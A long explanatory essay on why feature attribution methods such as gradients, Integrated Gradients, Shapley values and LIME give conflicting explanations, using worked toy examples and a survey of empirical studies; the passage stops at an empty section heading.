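# Conflicting feature attributions: method error, different questions, or no fact about credit

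## What attribution methods compute, and three ways to read a conflict between them

Feature attribution methods are techniques for explaining single outputs of a machine-learning model. They treat the model as a function f that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns one number. The features might be a borrower's income and age, and the output the probability that the borrower will default. For an image classifier, the features might be the brightness of every pixel in a picture, and the output the score for the label "dog". An attribution is a second list, with one number per feature, meant to measure how much that feature contributed to the output.

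People want such lists because nobody can read a large model directly. A lender that refuses a loan may have to give a reason, and a hospital needs to know whether its X-ray model relies on the lung or on a watermark. But researchers have invented dozens of attribution methods, and two of them can return conflicting lists for the same model and input. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked data scientists what they count as a conflict. Most compare the top features, their order and their signs rather than the raw numbers, because the methods use different scales.

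When two methods give conflicting feature attributions, one of them may be wrong, they may measure different things, or there may be no single correct way to divide the credit. The difference matters because a faulty method should be discarded, while a method that measures something else is still useful to people who need that measurement.

### The methods

Most attribution methods compare the actual input with a case in which a feature is absent. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that people assign blame in the same way, by imagining how things would have gone without the thing they blame. A model that expects a thousand numbers will not run on 999, so the missing one needs a substitute, called the baseline. The baseline can be zero, the average value in the data, or a black or blurred image. The choice affects the result. *On the Disagreement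 in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, warns that regions whose values match a constant baseline can score low even when they are important.

A value function, written v, extends the idea to several absent features at once. For any set S of features, v(S) is the value taken as the model's output when only the features in S are present. The simplest value function sets every feature outside S to its baseline value and runs the model.

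The gradient for feature i is the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ at the input, the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes slightly while the other features stay fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) ranked the pixels of an image by the size of this slope, on the reasoning that the pixels with the steepest slopes need to change the least to affect the score the most.

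Leave-one-out compares the full input with the input minus one feature:

v(all features) − v(all features except i)

For images, where the removed part is usually a patch, the method is called occlusion. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) presents a framework covering 26 methods and lists this one beside its reverse, which adds one feature to an empty input and computes v({i}) − v(∅).

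Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, repairs a weakness of the plain gradient. Take a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives x no credit, although x is the only thing that moved the output. Integrated Gradients instead travels in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the slopes along the way:

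IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. The first factor of the formula also shows the baseline problem clearly, because a black pixel measured against a black baseline scores exactly zero, however much the model relies on it.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Line the features up in some order, switch them on one at a time, and note how far v jumps when feature i comes in. Then average that jump over every possible order. With d features, and S running over all the sets that leave out i, this comes to

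φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), is the Shapley value for a particular value function v, where v(S) is the model's expected output given only the features in S. Later versions of SHAP use other value functions. Merrick and Taly (2019) show in *The Explanation Game* that subtle differences between value functions can cause large differences in the attributions for a single prediction.

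*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the input by switching off random parts of it, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear formula to the outputs. The coefficients of that formula are the attribution. The fit weights each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original, so closer copies count for more. Someone has to choose σ, the kernel width.

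### One function, several answers

Suppose a building has two smoke detectors and a heat sensor, and a model turns their readings into a danger score:

f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂ + 0.3·x₃

Each sensor reads 0 or 1. The smoke term is 1 if one or both smoke detectors have gone off. The heat sensor adds 0.3 when it reads 1, whatever the smoke detectors read. All three sensors now read 1, so the score is 1.3. At the baseline, every sensor reads 0 and the score is 0.

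The slope for x₁ is 1 − x₂, which is 0 at this input. The slope for x₂ is also 0, and the slope for x₃ is 0.3, so the gradient gives (0, 0, 0.3). Leave-one-out also gives (0, 0, 0.3). Switching off one smoke detector leaves the score at 1.3 because the other is still on, while switching off the heat sensor lowers the score to 1.0.

Integrated Gradients raises all three readings together. When each is at α, the slope for x₁ is 1 − α, which averages 0.5 over the path, so the attributions are (0.5, 0.5, 0.3). The Shapley value gives the same attributions, because each smoke detector adds 1 in the half of the orders where it comes before the other and nothing in the rest. Adding each sensor alone to the baseline gives (1, 1, 0.3).

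| Method | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Heat sensor | Sum | Rank of heat sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | first |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | first |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 | last |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 | last |
| Each feature alone | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 2.3 | last |

LIME has no row because its scores depend on the kernel width, σ. Suppose we fit LIME to all eight on–off combinations, using each once, set D² to the number of sensors switched off, and omit the penalty that keeps LIME's formula short. Each smoke detector then gets w/(1 + w), where w = exp(−1/σ²), and the heat sensor gets 0.3. The scores approach the Shapley list as the kernel widens and w nears 1, and the leave-one-out list as it narrows and w nears 0. The heat sensor drops from first to last as the width rises past about 1.09.

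So the heat sensor can be either the most or the least important feature, depending on the attribution method, even though every number in the table is correct. The function fits on one line, so conflicts like this can occur even when the model isn't opaque.

The methods disagree here because of the product x₁·x₂, which is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature on the output depends on the value of another. Without this term, every method above, including LIME, returns (1, 1, 0.3). With it, even methods that use the same data can give different attributions, as leave-one-out, the Shapley value and the each-feature-alone rule do from the same eight values of v. Covert and colleagues describe a method by how it removes features, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises the result. These three methods differ only in the summary.

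The choice of baseline can change the attributions just as much. If the baseline is (1, 0, 0), a building whose first detector is always on, the Integrated Gradients attribution drops to (0, 0, 0.3), because the score was already 1 before the second detector went off. *GRANITE* (2026) includes both sources of disagreement in its definition of the problem, counting two attributions of the same type as disagreeing when they differ because of masking, meaning how absent features are treated, or because of how interactions are treated.

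### Three readings

On the error reading, at least one of the conflicting methods gives a wrong answer to the question people use it for. The conflict should disappear once somebody finds the faulty method and repairs or drops it. Experimenters should be able to catch that method by testing on a model whose workings they know, where it should miss the known answer and a sound method should find it. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, suggest a minimal version of this test, in which the method should be able to recover a model that is itself linear. The alarm function without its product term is such a model, and every method above gets it right. Passing is therefore little evidence of how a method handles models with interactions, where the conflicts start.

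On the different-questions reading, each method correctly computes the answer to its own well-defined question. Some of these questions are easy to state. An engineer who wants to know whether the alarm would still work if one sensor failed should use leave-one-out. If she wants to know what a sensor could do if all the others failed, she should add it alone to the baseline. On this reading, a conflict disappears once the user specifies the question and its baseline and value function. In tests with a known answer, each method should pass the test that matches its question and may well fail the others, so the ranking of methods should change whenever the test does.

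According to the indeterminacy reading, no fact about the model determines how credit for the output divides among the features. The score rose by 1.3, and nobody disputes that the heat sensor contributed 0.3, but either smoke detector would have produced the remaining 1.0 without the other. Symmetry requires equal credit for the two detectors, which allows 0 each, 0.5 each or 1 each. Only the further requirement that credit sum to the total picks out 0.5, and people have to add that requirement because it isn't part of the function. If this reading is right, neither more computation nor a closer look at the model will end the conflict, though people can end it by adopting a convention. Known-answer tests should work well where features act separately, but where features interact, the experimenters would have to stipulate the answer before they could mark any method wrong.

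The indeterminacy and different-questions readings both accept every number in the table. They disagree about whether the plain question that attribution is supposed to settle, "how much did each sensor contribute?", has an answer. A defender of the different-questions reading can treat it as a loose way of asking one of the precise questions, so it has an answer once the speaker says which one she meant. A defender of indeterminacy holds that only the precise questions have answers.

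There is also a reason to be cautious about the different-questions reading. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, treat an attribution as a statistic of a function, much as a mean is a statistic of a dataset. They hold that a statistic has an interpretation only if it formalises some intuitive concept and the link between the two is clear. Methods that give very different lists cannot all formalise the same concept of an important feature, but some may formalise nothing that anybody wanted to know. The question that leave-one-out answers can be stated in a single sentence. For the Shapley value, the exact question is "how far does v jump, on average, when this feature comes in at a random point?", and it is less obvious who needs the answer. Merrick and Taly offer a more intuitive interpretation, in which the attribution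 explains a contrast between this input and a set of reference inputs, but this doesn't explain why the difference should be divided in this particular way.

### Two kinds of error

"Error" covers two different failures. An estimation error is a failure to compute the quantity that defines the method. Estimation errors are common because the exact quantities can take a lot of computation. Three sensors have only six orders, but thirty features have over a billion subsets, so software uses a sample. Suppose a program draws ten random orders for the alarm, and the first smoke detector comes before the second in seven of them. The program will report (0.7, 0.3, 0.3), and a reader will take the first detector to be more than twice as important as the second, though the two are identical. More sampling fixes this, and Merrick and Taly show how to put confidence intervals on the results so that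 users can see how far to trust them.

Integrated Gradients also has approximation error, because a computer replaces the integral with a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues say it usually takes 20 to 300 calls to the network. With 20 steps, and the slope taken at the start of each, the smoke detectors get 0.525 each instead of 0.5. The error is detectable because the scores sum to 1.35, while completeness requires 1.3. The same check can't detect sampling error in Shapley values, because the jumps in any single order already add up to 1.3, and so does an estimate like (0.7, 0.3, 0.3). With only one step, Integrated Gradients gives the slope at one end of the path, which is (0, 0, 0.3) at the input and (1, 1, 0.3) at the baseline. On this function, Integrated Gradients with far too few steps can therefore give the same scores as either of its rivals, and an apparently deep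 conflict between methods may be due only to a software setting.

In a wrong-target error, the method correctly computes a quantity that does not answer the user's question. Bordt and colleagues compare this with the p-value in statistics, which is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. People regularly misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

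Attributions are also easy to misread. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers wanted to know which eligibility criteria affected a trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. They concluded that criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect. This does not follow in general. Take f = x₁·x₂ − 0.5·x₁ at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of zero. Adding x₁ first lowers the output by 0.5, and adding it second raises the output by 0.5, so its Shapley value is exactly zero. Yet removing x₁ from the full input changes the output from 0.5 to 0. With the alarm function, someone who reads the Shapley value of 0.5 as "the score will fall if this detector fails" is mistaken, and so is someone who reads the gradient of 0 as "the model ignores this detector".

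Wrong-target error borders on the different-questions reading. Two conflicting lists are harmless when two people with different questions each consult the right one, but the same lists contain an error when one person with one question believes both. Whether there is an error therefore depends on the user's question, which a comparison of the methods alone leaves out. Anyone who blames a conflict on wrong-target error already accepts half of the different-questions reading, because they allow that the method computed something correctly. Blaming estimation error doesn't involve that concession.

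This suggests an order for investigating a conflict. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, recommend checking that both methods explain the same output over the same features, then comparing their value functions and baselines, then measuring each method's approximation error against a run with more computation. They count a conflict as substantive only if it remains after all these checks. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value still disagree on the alarm function, even with the same output, features, baseline and value function and no approximation. The protocol rules out the simpler explanations but doesn't settle which of the three readings is right.

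### Missing evidence and missing facts

A conflict can also persist because nobody has gathered enough evidence, which is easy to confuse with indeterminacy. Suppose an auditor can run the alarm model but cannot read its formula. She runs it with all three sensors on, then with each one switched off in turn, and gets scores of 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 and 1.0. Those results fit both the alarm function and 1 + 0.3·x₃, a broken model that ignores both smoke detectors and always reports a danger of at least 1. Each detector has a Shapley value of 0.5 in the working model and zero in the broken one. There is a fact about which value is correct, but her evidence underdetermines it. One more run, with both smoke detectors off and the third sensor on, would tell her which of the two models she has, because the working model would return 0.3 and the broken one 1.3.

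Indeterminacy is whatever remains unsettled after every possible run of the model. The literature does not always distinguish it from underdetermination. Sarpong and Commey observe that different paths from baseline to input split the same total differently, and call attribution "underdetermined without additional assumptions". No further evidence about the model would settle which split is right, so their case is closer to indeterminacy as defined here.

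The auditor's two candidate models also illustrate a conflict between models. Both return 1.3 when all three sensors are on, yet the Shapley value gives them different attributions, correctly, because they are different functions that agree at that point. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found this to be common in practice. Across 20 datasets, when two trained models made the same prediction, at least one of their top three features differed in 76.8% of cases, and they had no top-three feature in common in 8.0%. This is a serious problem for an auditor who wants to know why an applicant got a particular decision and could have been looking at either model, but it is not evidence against the attribution method. The conflicts discussed here are between methods applied to the same model, as in the table.

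Different conflicts can call for different readings. When a ten-order sample of Shapley values differs from the exact ones, the difference is estimation error. Leave-one-out and the each-feature-alone rule differ because they answer different questions. The best candidate for indeterminacy is a pair of methods that are both meant to divide the same total but divide it differently. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree in the alarm example, but Sundararajan and colleagues show that they differ for the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero and an input of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. The output is 1. Integrated Gradients gives all of it to x₁, because x₁ is smaller and so sets the minimum. The Shapley value gives each feature a half, because the output stays at zero unless both features rise above the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues, who were recommending their own method, wrote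 that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective".

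## How often attribution methods conflict, and what people infer from it

The alarm function has only three sensors and one product term, so it can't show how often attribution methods conflict on the models people use. To measure this, Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods in their daily work at three American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always run more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods conflict. The researchers recruited through mailing lists for explainable machine learning, so these shares may be higher than among data scientists in general.

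Twenty-one of the data scientists said explanations conflict if they have different sets of top features, 19 if they give the same feature opposite signs, and 18 if they order the top features differently. Sixteen also cared about the order of particular pairs of features, such as salary and credit score.

### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them look only at the top k features of each list, ranked by size with the sign ignored:

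- Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that appear in both lists.
- Rank agreement is the share that appear in both lists at the same position.
- Sign agreement is the share that appear in both lists with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

The other two measures work on any set of features the user picks. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that appear in the same order in both lists.

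Suppose two methods explain why a model predicted that a loan applicant was likely to default:

| Feature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | +0.40 | +2.0 |
| Income | −0.30 | −3.0 |
| Age | +0.20 | −1.0 |
| Savings | −0.10 | −0.5 |
| Years in job | −0.05 | −0.2 |

With k = 3, feature agreement is 1, because both lists have debt, income and age as their top three features. Sign agreement is 2/3, because age changes sign. Rank agreement is 1/3, because only age keeps its position, and signed rank agreement is therefore 0. Across all five features, the lists reverse one pair out of ten, so pairwise rank agreement is 0.9. Rank correlation is also 0.9. Since the same two lists score 1 on feature agreement and 0 on signed rank agreement, a disagreement rate means little unless the measure is stated.

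### Results for tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, Gradient×Input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear formula to the model's outputs on subsets of the features. Gradient×Input multiplies the gradient for each feature by that feature's value, and SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the input.

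They applied the methods to two tabular datasets: COMPAS, which describes 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each, and German Credit, which describes 1,000 loan applicants with 20. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. They did not use the gradient methods on the two tree models, which have no usable gradients. They also tested ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and a recurrent network that sorts news by topic.

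To limit estimation error, they raised the number of samples for the sampling-based methods until the attributions stopped changing much. On COMPAS, they ran KernelSHAP on all 128 subsets of the seven features, which gives exact Shapley values. Sampling noise therefore explains little of the conflict they found.

The methods often conflicted. For the neural network on COMPAS, at least ten of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. Agreement was generally lower on German Credit, which has more features. On news text, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs, so on average about one word or fewer held the same position in both lists. On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of a picture, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.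 Because the two pairs also use different methods, feature size may not be the only reason for the gap.

On the tables, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but each of the first two conflicted strongly with each of the other two. This split follows from the formulas, because the gradient and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients multiply slopes by the feature's value or its distance from the baseline. A feature with a steep slope and a value of zero can therefore rank first by slope and last by product. Random errors would not group the methods by formula, so the pattern favours the different-questions reading for these pairs, although a flaw shared by both methods in a group could also produce it.

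The methods also conflicted at least as much on the neural networks as on logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the true explanation is harder to find for a complex model, so the methods produce "differently false explanations". This attributes the conflict to method error, but interactions can cause conflict even when every number is correct, as they did in the alarm function. If neural networks contain more interactions than logistic regressions, the methods should also conflict more on them even if each computes its own quantity perfectly.

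### How practitioners pick a side

In a second study, 25 other people, about half from universities and half from companies, each compared five pairs of attributions for the COMPAS neural network. In 68% of responses, they said the two attributions mostly or completely disagreed. This figure isn't an estimate of how often conflicts occur, because the researchers chose the examples. They describe the examples as covering a range of agreement levels in the main text, but as the defendants with the highest rank correlation in an appendix.

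When participants saw a conflict, they had to say which list they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts that involved it, and Gradient×Input in only 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was, and another third concerned how well the list matched their intuition. The belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data accounted for a further 23%.

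None of these reasons involves checking the list against the model. Relying on intuition is especially risky because people often run attribution methods to find out whether a model is doing something unreasonable. One participant noticed that Gradient×Input gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race, and thought the data might be biased. If the model did rely on race, anyone who picked the more sensible-looking list would miss it.

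In 38% of cases participants answered "it depends". One explained that "the two methods have different interpretations" and that the choice depended on whether she wanted a comparison with a baseline or a description of the model's behaviour close to the input. So at least one practitioner concluded without help that the methods answer different questions.

Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Half of them used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite algorithm, 36% had no way of resolving the conflict, and 14% would use a metric of how faithful an explanation is to the model. Krishna and colleagues add the first two groups together and report that 86% of participants, or 12 of the 14, used ad hoc rules or were unsure what to do.

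### Agreement as a test of validity

Researchers have also drawn conclusions from such conflicts. Attention weights are numbers that control how much a language model draws on each word in a text. Many people read them as an explanation of the model's output. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued against this reading, partly because attention weights correlated poorly with the rankings from leave-one-out and Gradient×Input.

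Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, tested whether that inference is sound. They compared attention with LIME, Integrated Gradients and three other attribution methods on five sets of texts, using a small transformer called DistilBERT and an older recurrent network. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On DistilBERT, attention's average τ with the attribution methods ranged from 0.05 to 0.27.

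By Jain and Wallace's standard, that counts against attention. But the attribution methods often correlated no better with one another. In detecting duplicate questions, LIME had a τ of 0.003 with DeepLIFT, a method that compares the network's internal activations with those for a baseline input. If low correlation disqualifies attention, it also disqualifies most of the methods used to evaluate it.

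Neely and colleagues also object to correlating full rankings. For one sentence from a film review, the methods highlighted roughly the same words, yet the average Kendall's τ between their rankings was 0.01. Kendall's τ gives the order of two negligible words as much weight as the order of the top two, so disagreement at the bottom of the rankings can hide agreement at the top. *Order in the Court* (2021), the workshop paper that preceded this study, allows rank correlation as an objective evaluation only where a ground-truth ranking is available.

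Their third objection is that a single ideal ranking may not exist. When a word in one sentence contradicts a word in another, it is unclear which matters more. Several rankings may then be equally faithful, and a low correlation between them would make sound methods look faulty.

One of their results does point to error. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate SHAP. On two datasets of film-review sentiment, the τ between them was 0.70 and 0.81 with the recurrent network, but between 0.04 and 0.18 with DistilBERT. Two good approximations of the same quantity can't differ that much, so at least one probably has a large estimation error on DistilBERT, unless a difference in settings gave them different targets.

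Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and checking whether the explanations match human intuition about the task. This advice has the same weakness as the practitioners' habit, because intuition is about how the task should be done, and the model may be doing something else.

### Faithfulness metrics conflict as well

A faithfulness metric scores how well an explanation matches the model's behaviour, usually by changing parts of the input and comparing the effect with the one the explanation implies. In 2023, *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compared these metrics on tabular data and found that they disagree with each other, which limits their use in settling conflicts between attribution methods.

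Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine how these criteria come to disagree. The metrics they discuss include comprehensiveness, which measures how far the model's score falls when the top features are removed, and sufficiency, which measures how far it falls when only the top features remain. A faithful explanation should produce a large drop on comprehensiveness and a small one on sufficiency.

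Leave-one-out and the Shapley value conflict even on the alarm function. If each method can select only one sensor, leave-one-out selects the heat sensor and the Shapley value selects a smoke detector.

| Sensor named | Loss when it is removed (higher is better) | Loss when only it remains (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Heat sensor (leave-one-out) | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Smoke detector (Shapley value) | 0 | 0.3 |

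Leave-one-out does better on comprehensiveness, and the Shapley value does better on sufficiency. For a single feature, comprehensiveness is the same calculation as leave-one-out, so no other method can beat leave-one-out on it. A metric that shares a formula with one method isn't a fair way to compare that method with another.

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of conflict between metrics: people may hold rival concepts of faithfulness, make one shared concept precise in different ways, or measure one agreed quantity with different errors. They argue mainly for the second. They rewrite each of eight metrics as a set of comparisons, a rule for judging the model's response to each comparison, and a rule for combining the judgements. The rewritten metrics rank explanations exactly as the originals do, so the metrics differ in what they measure, not in how accurately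 they measure it.

This is the different-questions reading applied to the metrics. A list of important features can mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and there is no definite claim to check until someone says which. On this account, an auditor should choose a metric to fit the use. For instance, American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues find that this setting justifies some choices in a procedure proposed by Wells Fargo researchers but does not settle others.

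Another approach is to grade the metrics. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes diagnosticity, the probability that a metric gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. Computing it requires knowing beforehand which explanation is more faithful. Shanklin and colleagues note that the study avoided this problem by comparing faithful explanations with random ones. A metric can do well on that test and still not help us choose between leave-one-out and the Shapley value, since neither is random.

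Conflicts also occur outside feature attribution. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness metrics to explanations written in ordinary language. On one dataset, the metrics gave opposite results in 48% of cases, averaged over four language models.

### Conflict inside one method

Attributions can conflict even when the method stays the same. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch trained a network to label each pixel of a satellite radar image as water or background. They explained its flood maps with occlusion, scoring each patch by how much occluding it changed the predicted probability of water in the rest of the flooded area.

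The model and the formula stayed fixed, while the patch varied in size, from 8 to 128 pixels across, and in filler. The filler was the darkest value in the image channel, the average value of dry ground, a random constant drawn from the surroundings, a patch from another image, or the original pixels in shuffled order. These changes alone produced ambiguous and sometimes contradictory maps.

Part of the reason is that larger patches tend to get larger scores because they destroy more of the image. A large square over a narrow river also covers the banks, so its single score mixes the effects of both, and no one can separate them afterwards.

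Water looks dark in radar images, so filling a patch with the darkest value can add false water to the scene. The resulting score then measures the effect of adding water, although the user probably wanted to know the effect of removing information. Each choice of filler value corresponds to a question that can be stated, such as "what if this patch were dry ground?", and to that extent the different-questions reading fits. But someone who takes the dark-filler map to show what the model relies on has made a wrong-target error, which they can't detect from the map alone.

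Schlegel and Hänsch ran into the same difficulty when they checked the maps. They deleted the highest-scoring regions first and measured how fast the prediction got worse. When they deleted regions by adding random noise, the network classified the noisy patches as water, whatever had been there before. The test worked only after they replaced water with average background and background with average water.

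### Whether trust requires agreement

Some philosophers of science still think agreement between methods is valuable evidence. The biologist Richard Levins wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that if several methods with different flaws give the same result, the flaws probably didn't cause it. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) applies this idea to explanations of neural networks.

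Some researchers treat agreement as necessary for trusting an explanation. In their view, methods with the same explanatory goal should give matching explanations of the same output and different explanations of different outputs. The second requirement guards against methods that agree regardless of what they are explaining.

Because methods might still agree by accident, Schuster and Boge first require each one to pass a test of its own. It must be stable, giving similar explanations for similar cases, and discriminating, giving distinct explanations for distinct cases. They write the stability condition as

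d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) < ε ⇒ d(X(zᵢ), X(zⱼ)) < δ

Here zᵢ and zⱼ are two cases, each an input and its output, and X(z) is the explanation of a case. The函数 d′ measures the distance between two cases, and d measures the distance between two explanations. The user sets the tolerances ε and δ to suit the context. Most saliency maps, the heatmaps that attribution methods draw over images, fail a version of the discrimination test in which researchers replace a trained network with a random one.

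Schuster and Boge accept that methods can all agree and be wrong. The alarm function is an example, since the gradient and leave-one-out both give the smoke detectors 0. An engineer who misreads the gradient scores as showing that the model ignores the detectors would only become more confident in that mistake after seeing the leave-one-out scores.

The stability condition is unreliable here because a method's attributions have to change suddenly to reflect a sudden change in the model. If the first smoke detector switches off, the score stays at 1.3, but leave-one-out's attribution to the second detector jumps from 0 to 1 because the smoke term now depends on that detector alone. A strict tolerance would reject leave-one-out for that jump, even though the jump is correct. The second detector's Shapley value also rises, from 0.5 to 1.

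Levins's argument also works only if the methods' flaws are independent, and attribution methods often share parts. Neely and colleagues found the highest correlations, reaching 0.97 on one dataset, between Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, which is built on Integrated Gradients. Developers can also produce agreement deliberately by controlling the amount of disagreement while training the model, as in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023). The methods may then agree about the new model, but that gives no evidence about which of them was right about the old one.

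The claim that agreement is necessary depends on what counts as the same goal. Schuster and Boge give "explaining an individual decision" as an example of a goal. If that counts as one goal, leave-one-out and the Shapley value share it, and because they conflict on the alarm, neither list would deserve trust. But an engineer who asks whether the alarm would survive the loss of one sensor can trust leave-one-out completely, whatever the Shapley value is. If two methods instead share a goal only when they target the same quantity, conflict does show that something went wrong, but the criterion then only checks for estimation error and doesn't apply to most of the conflicts that Krishna and colleagues counted.

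Between these extremes, a user may have one question and two methods that are both plausible ways of answering it. If the methods conflict, she has a reason to doubt at least one of them for that purpose. Schuster and Boge say that their evidence covers only failures to meet their criteria, and that nobody has yet measured how strongly meeting them correlates with being correct.

A high disagreement rate shows that attribution methods are not interchangeable. A lender who swaps one for another may give the same applicant different reasons for the same refusal. The rate doesn't show whether the conflict comes from method error, different questions, or the lack of any fact about credit, because all three readings allow for frequent conflict. On the alarm function, the rank correlation between leave-one-out and the Shapley value is −1, the lowest possible, although neither contains a mistake.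 Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP have a higher correlation on DistilBERT, but their conflict points to error because both are supposed to approximate the same quantity.

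## Mathematical analysis: when conflicting methods answer different questions

Comparing the formulas of two attribution methods can often explain why they conflict, while measuring how often they conflict cannot. Sarpong and Commey trace the differences between methods to five choices. Each method involves some of them, and people who run it with the default settings accept choices they may never have noticed.

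| Choice | Question it settles | Examples of methods affected |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | SHAP |
| Reference (one baseline or many) | Compared with what? | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |
| Path | By what route does the baseline turn into the input? | Integrated Gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | LIME, occlusion |
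| Conservation rule | What quantity goes back through the network, layer by layer? | Layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT |

Integrated Gradients takes a straight path from the baseline to the input, but other paths are possible. On the alarm function, a path that raises the first smoke detector to its final value before changing the second gives attributions of (1, 0, 0.3), and the reverse order gives (0, 1, 0.3). Every path gives the same total, because the total depends only on the endpoints.

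Some methods that work backwards through a neural network use conservation rules. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to what each one contributed, then repeats this down to the input. If a neuron has a score of 4 and received 3 from one neuron and 1 from another, those two get scores of 3 and 1. Some LRP rules give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, so it is hard to say what question LRP answers about the model's behaviour. But on a simple type of network, one common LRP rule gives exactly the same attributions as Gradient×Input, even though the two procedures look unrelated.

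A disagreement between two methods can be informative about the model even when they don't share a baseline. Suppose a function rises with a feature and then levels off, and the input lies on the flat part. The plain gradient, which has no baseline, is close to zero there, while Integrated Gradients attributes the whole rise to the feature. Anyone who knows both formulas can infer from the gap that the model responded strongly to the feature somewhere along the path and has almost stopped responding at the input. Sarpong and Commey therefore go too far when they conclude that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution.

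### A feature and its copy

Among Shapley methods, the choice of value function often matters most. Suppose a model has two inputs but uses only the first, so f = x₁. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both have mean zero. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0, so the method must divide a difference of 1 between the two inputs.

One value function, called interventional or marginal, replaces the absent features with values drawn from the data, regardless of the values of the features that are present. Another, called observational or conditional, infers the likely values of the absent features from those that are present.

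| Features present | v with independent replacement | v with inference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when x₂ is present alone. Independent replacement then draws x₁ from the data, where it averages 0, while inference uses the fact that x₁ must be 1 if x₂ is 1.

Two features have only two orders, so each Shapley value is the average of two jumps. With independent replacement,

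φ₁ = ½[(1 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = 1  and  φ₂ = ½[(0 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0

With inference,

φ₁ = ½[(1 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0.5  and  φ₂ = ½[(1 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0.5

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) work through the same case with features that are either 0 or 1. Again, the unused copy gets half the credit with inference and none with independent replacement.

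The attribution (1, 0) describes how the output responds when one input changes and the other stays fixed, while (0.5, 0.5) describes how much each feature's value reveals about the output. A person who sees only x₂ can predict the output perfectly, so x₂ is as informative as x₁, even though the model never uses x₂.

Inference also creates an interaction that the model doesn't contain. Once either feature is known, the other adds nothing, so leave-one-out with inference gives (0, 0).

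### True to the model or true to the data

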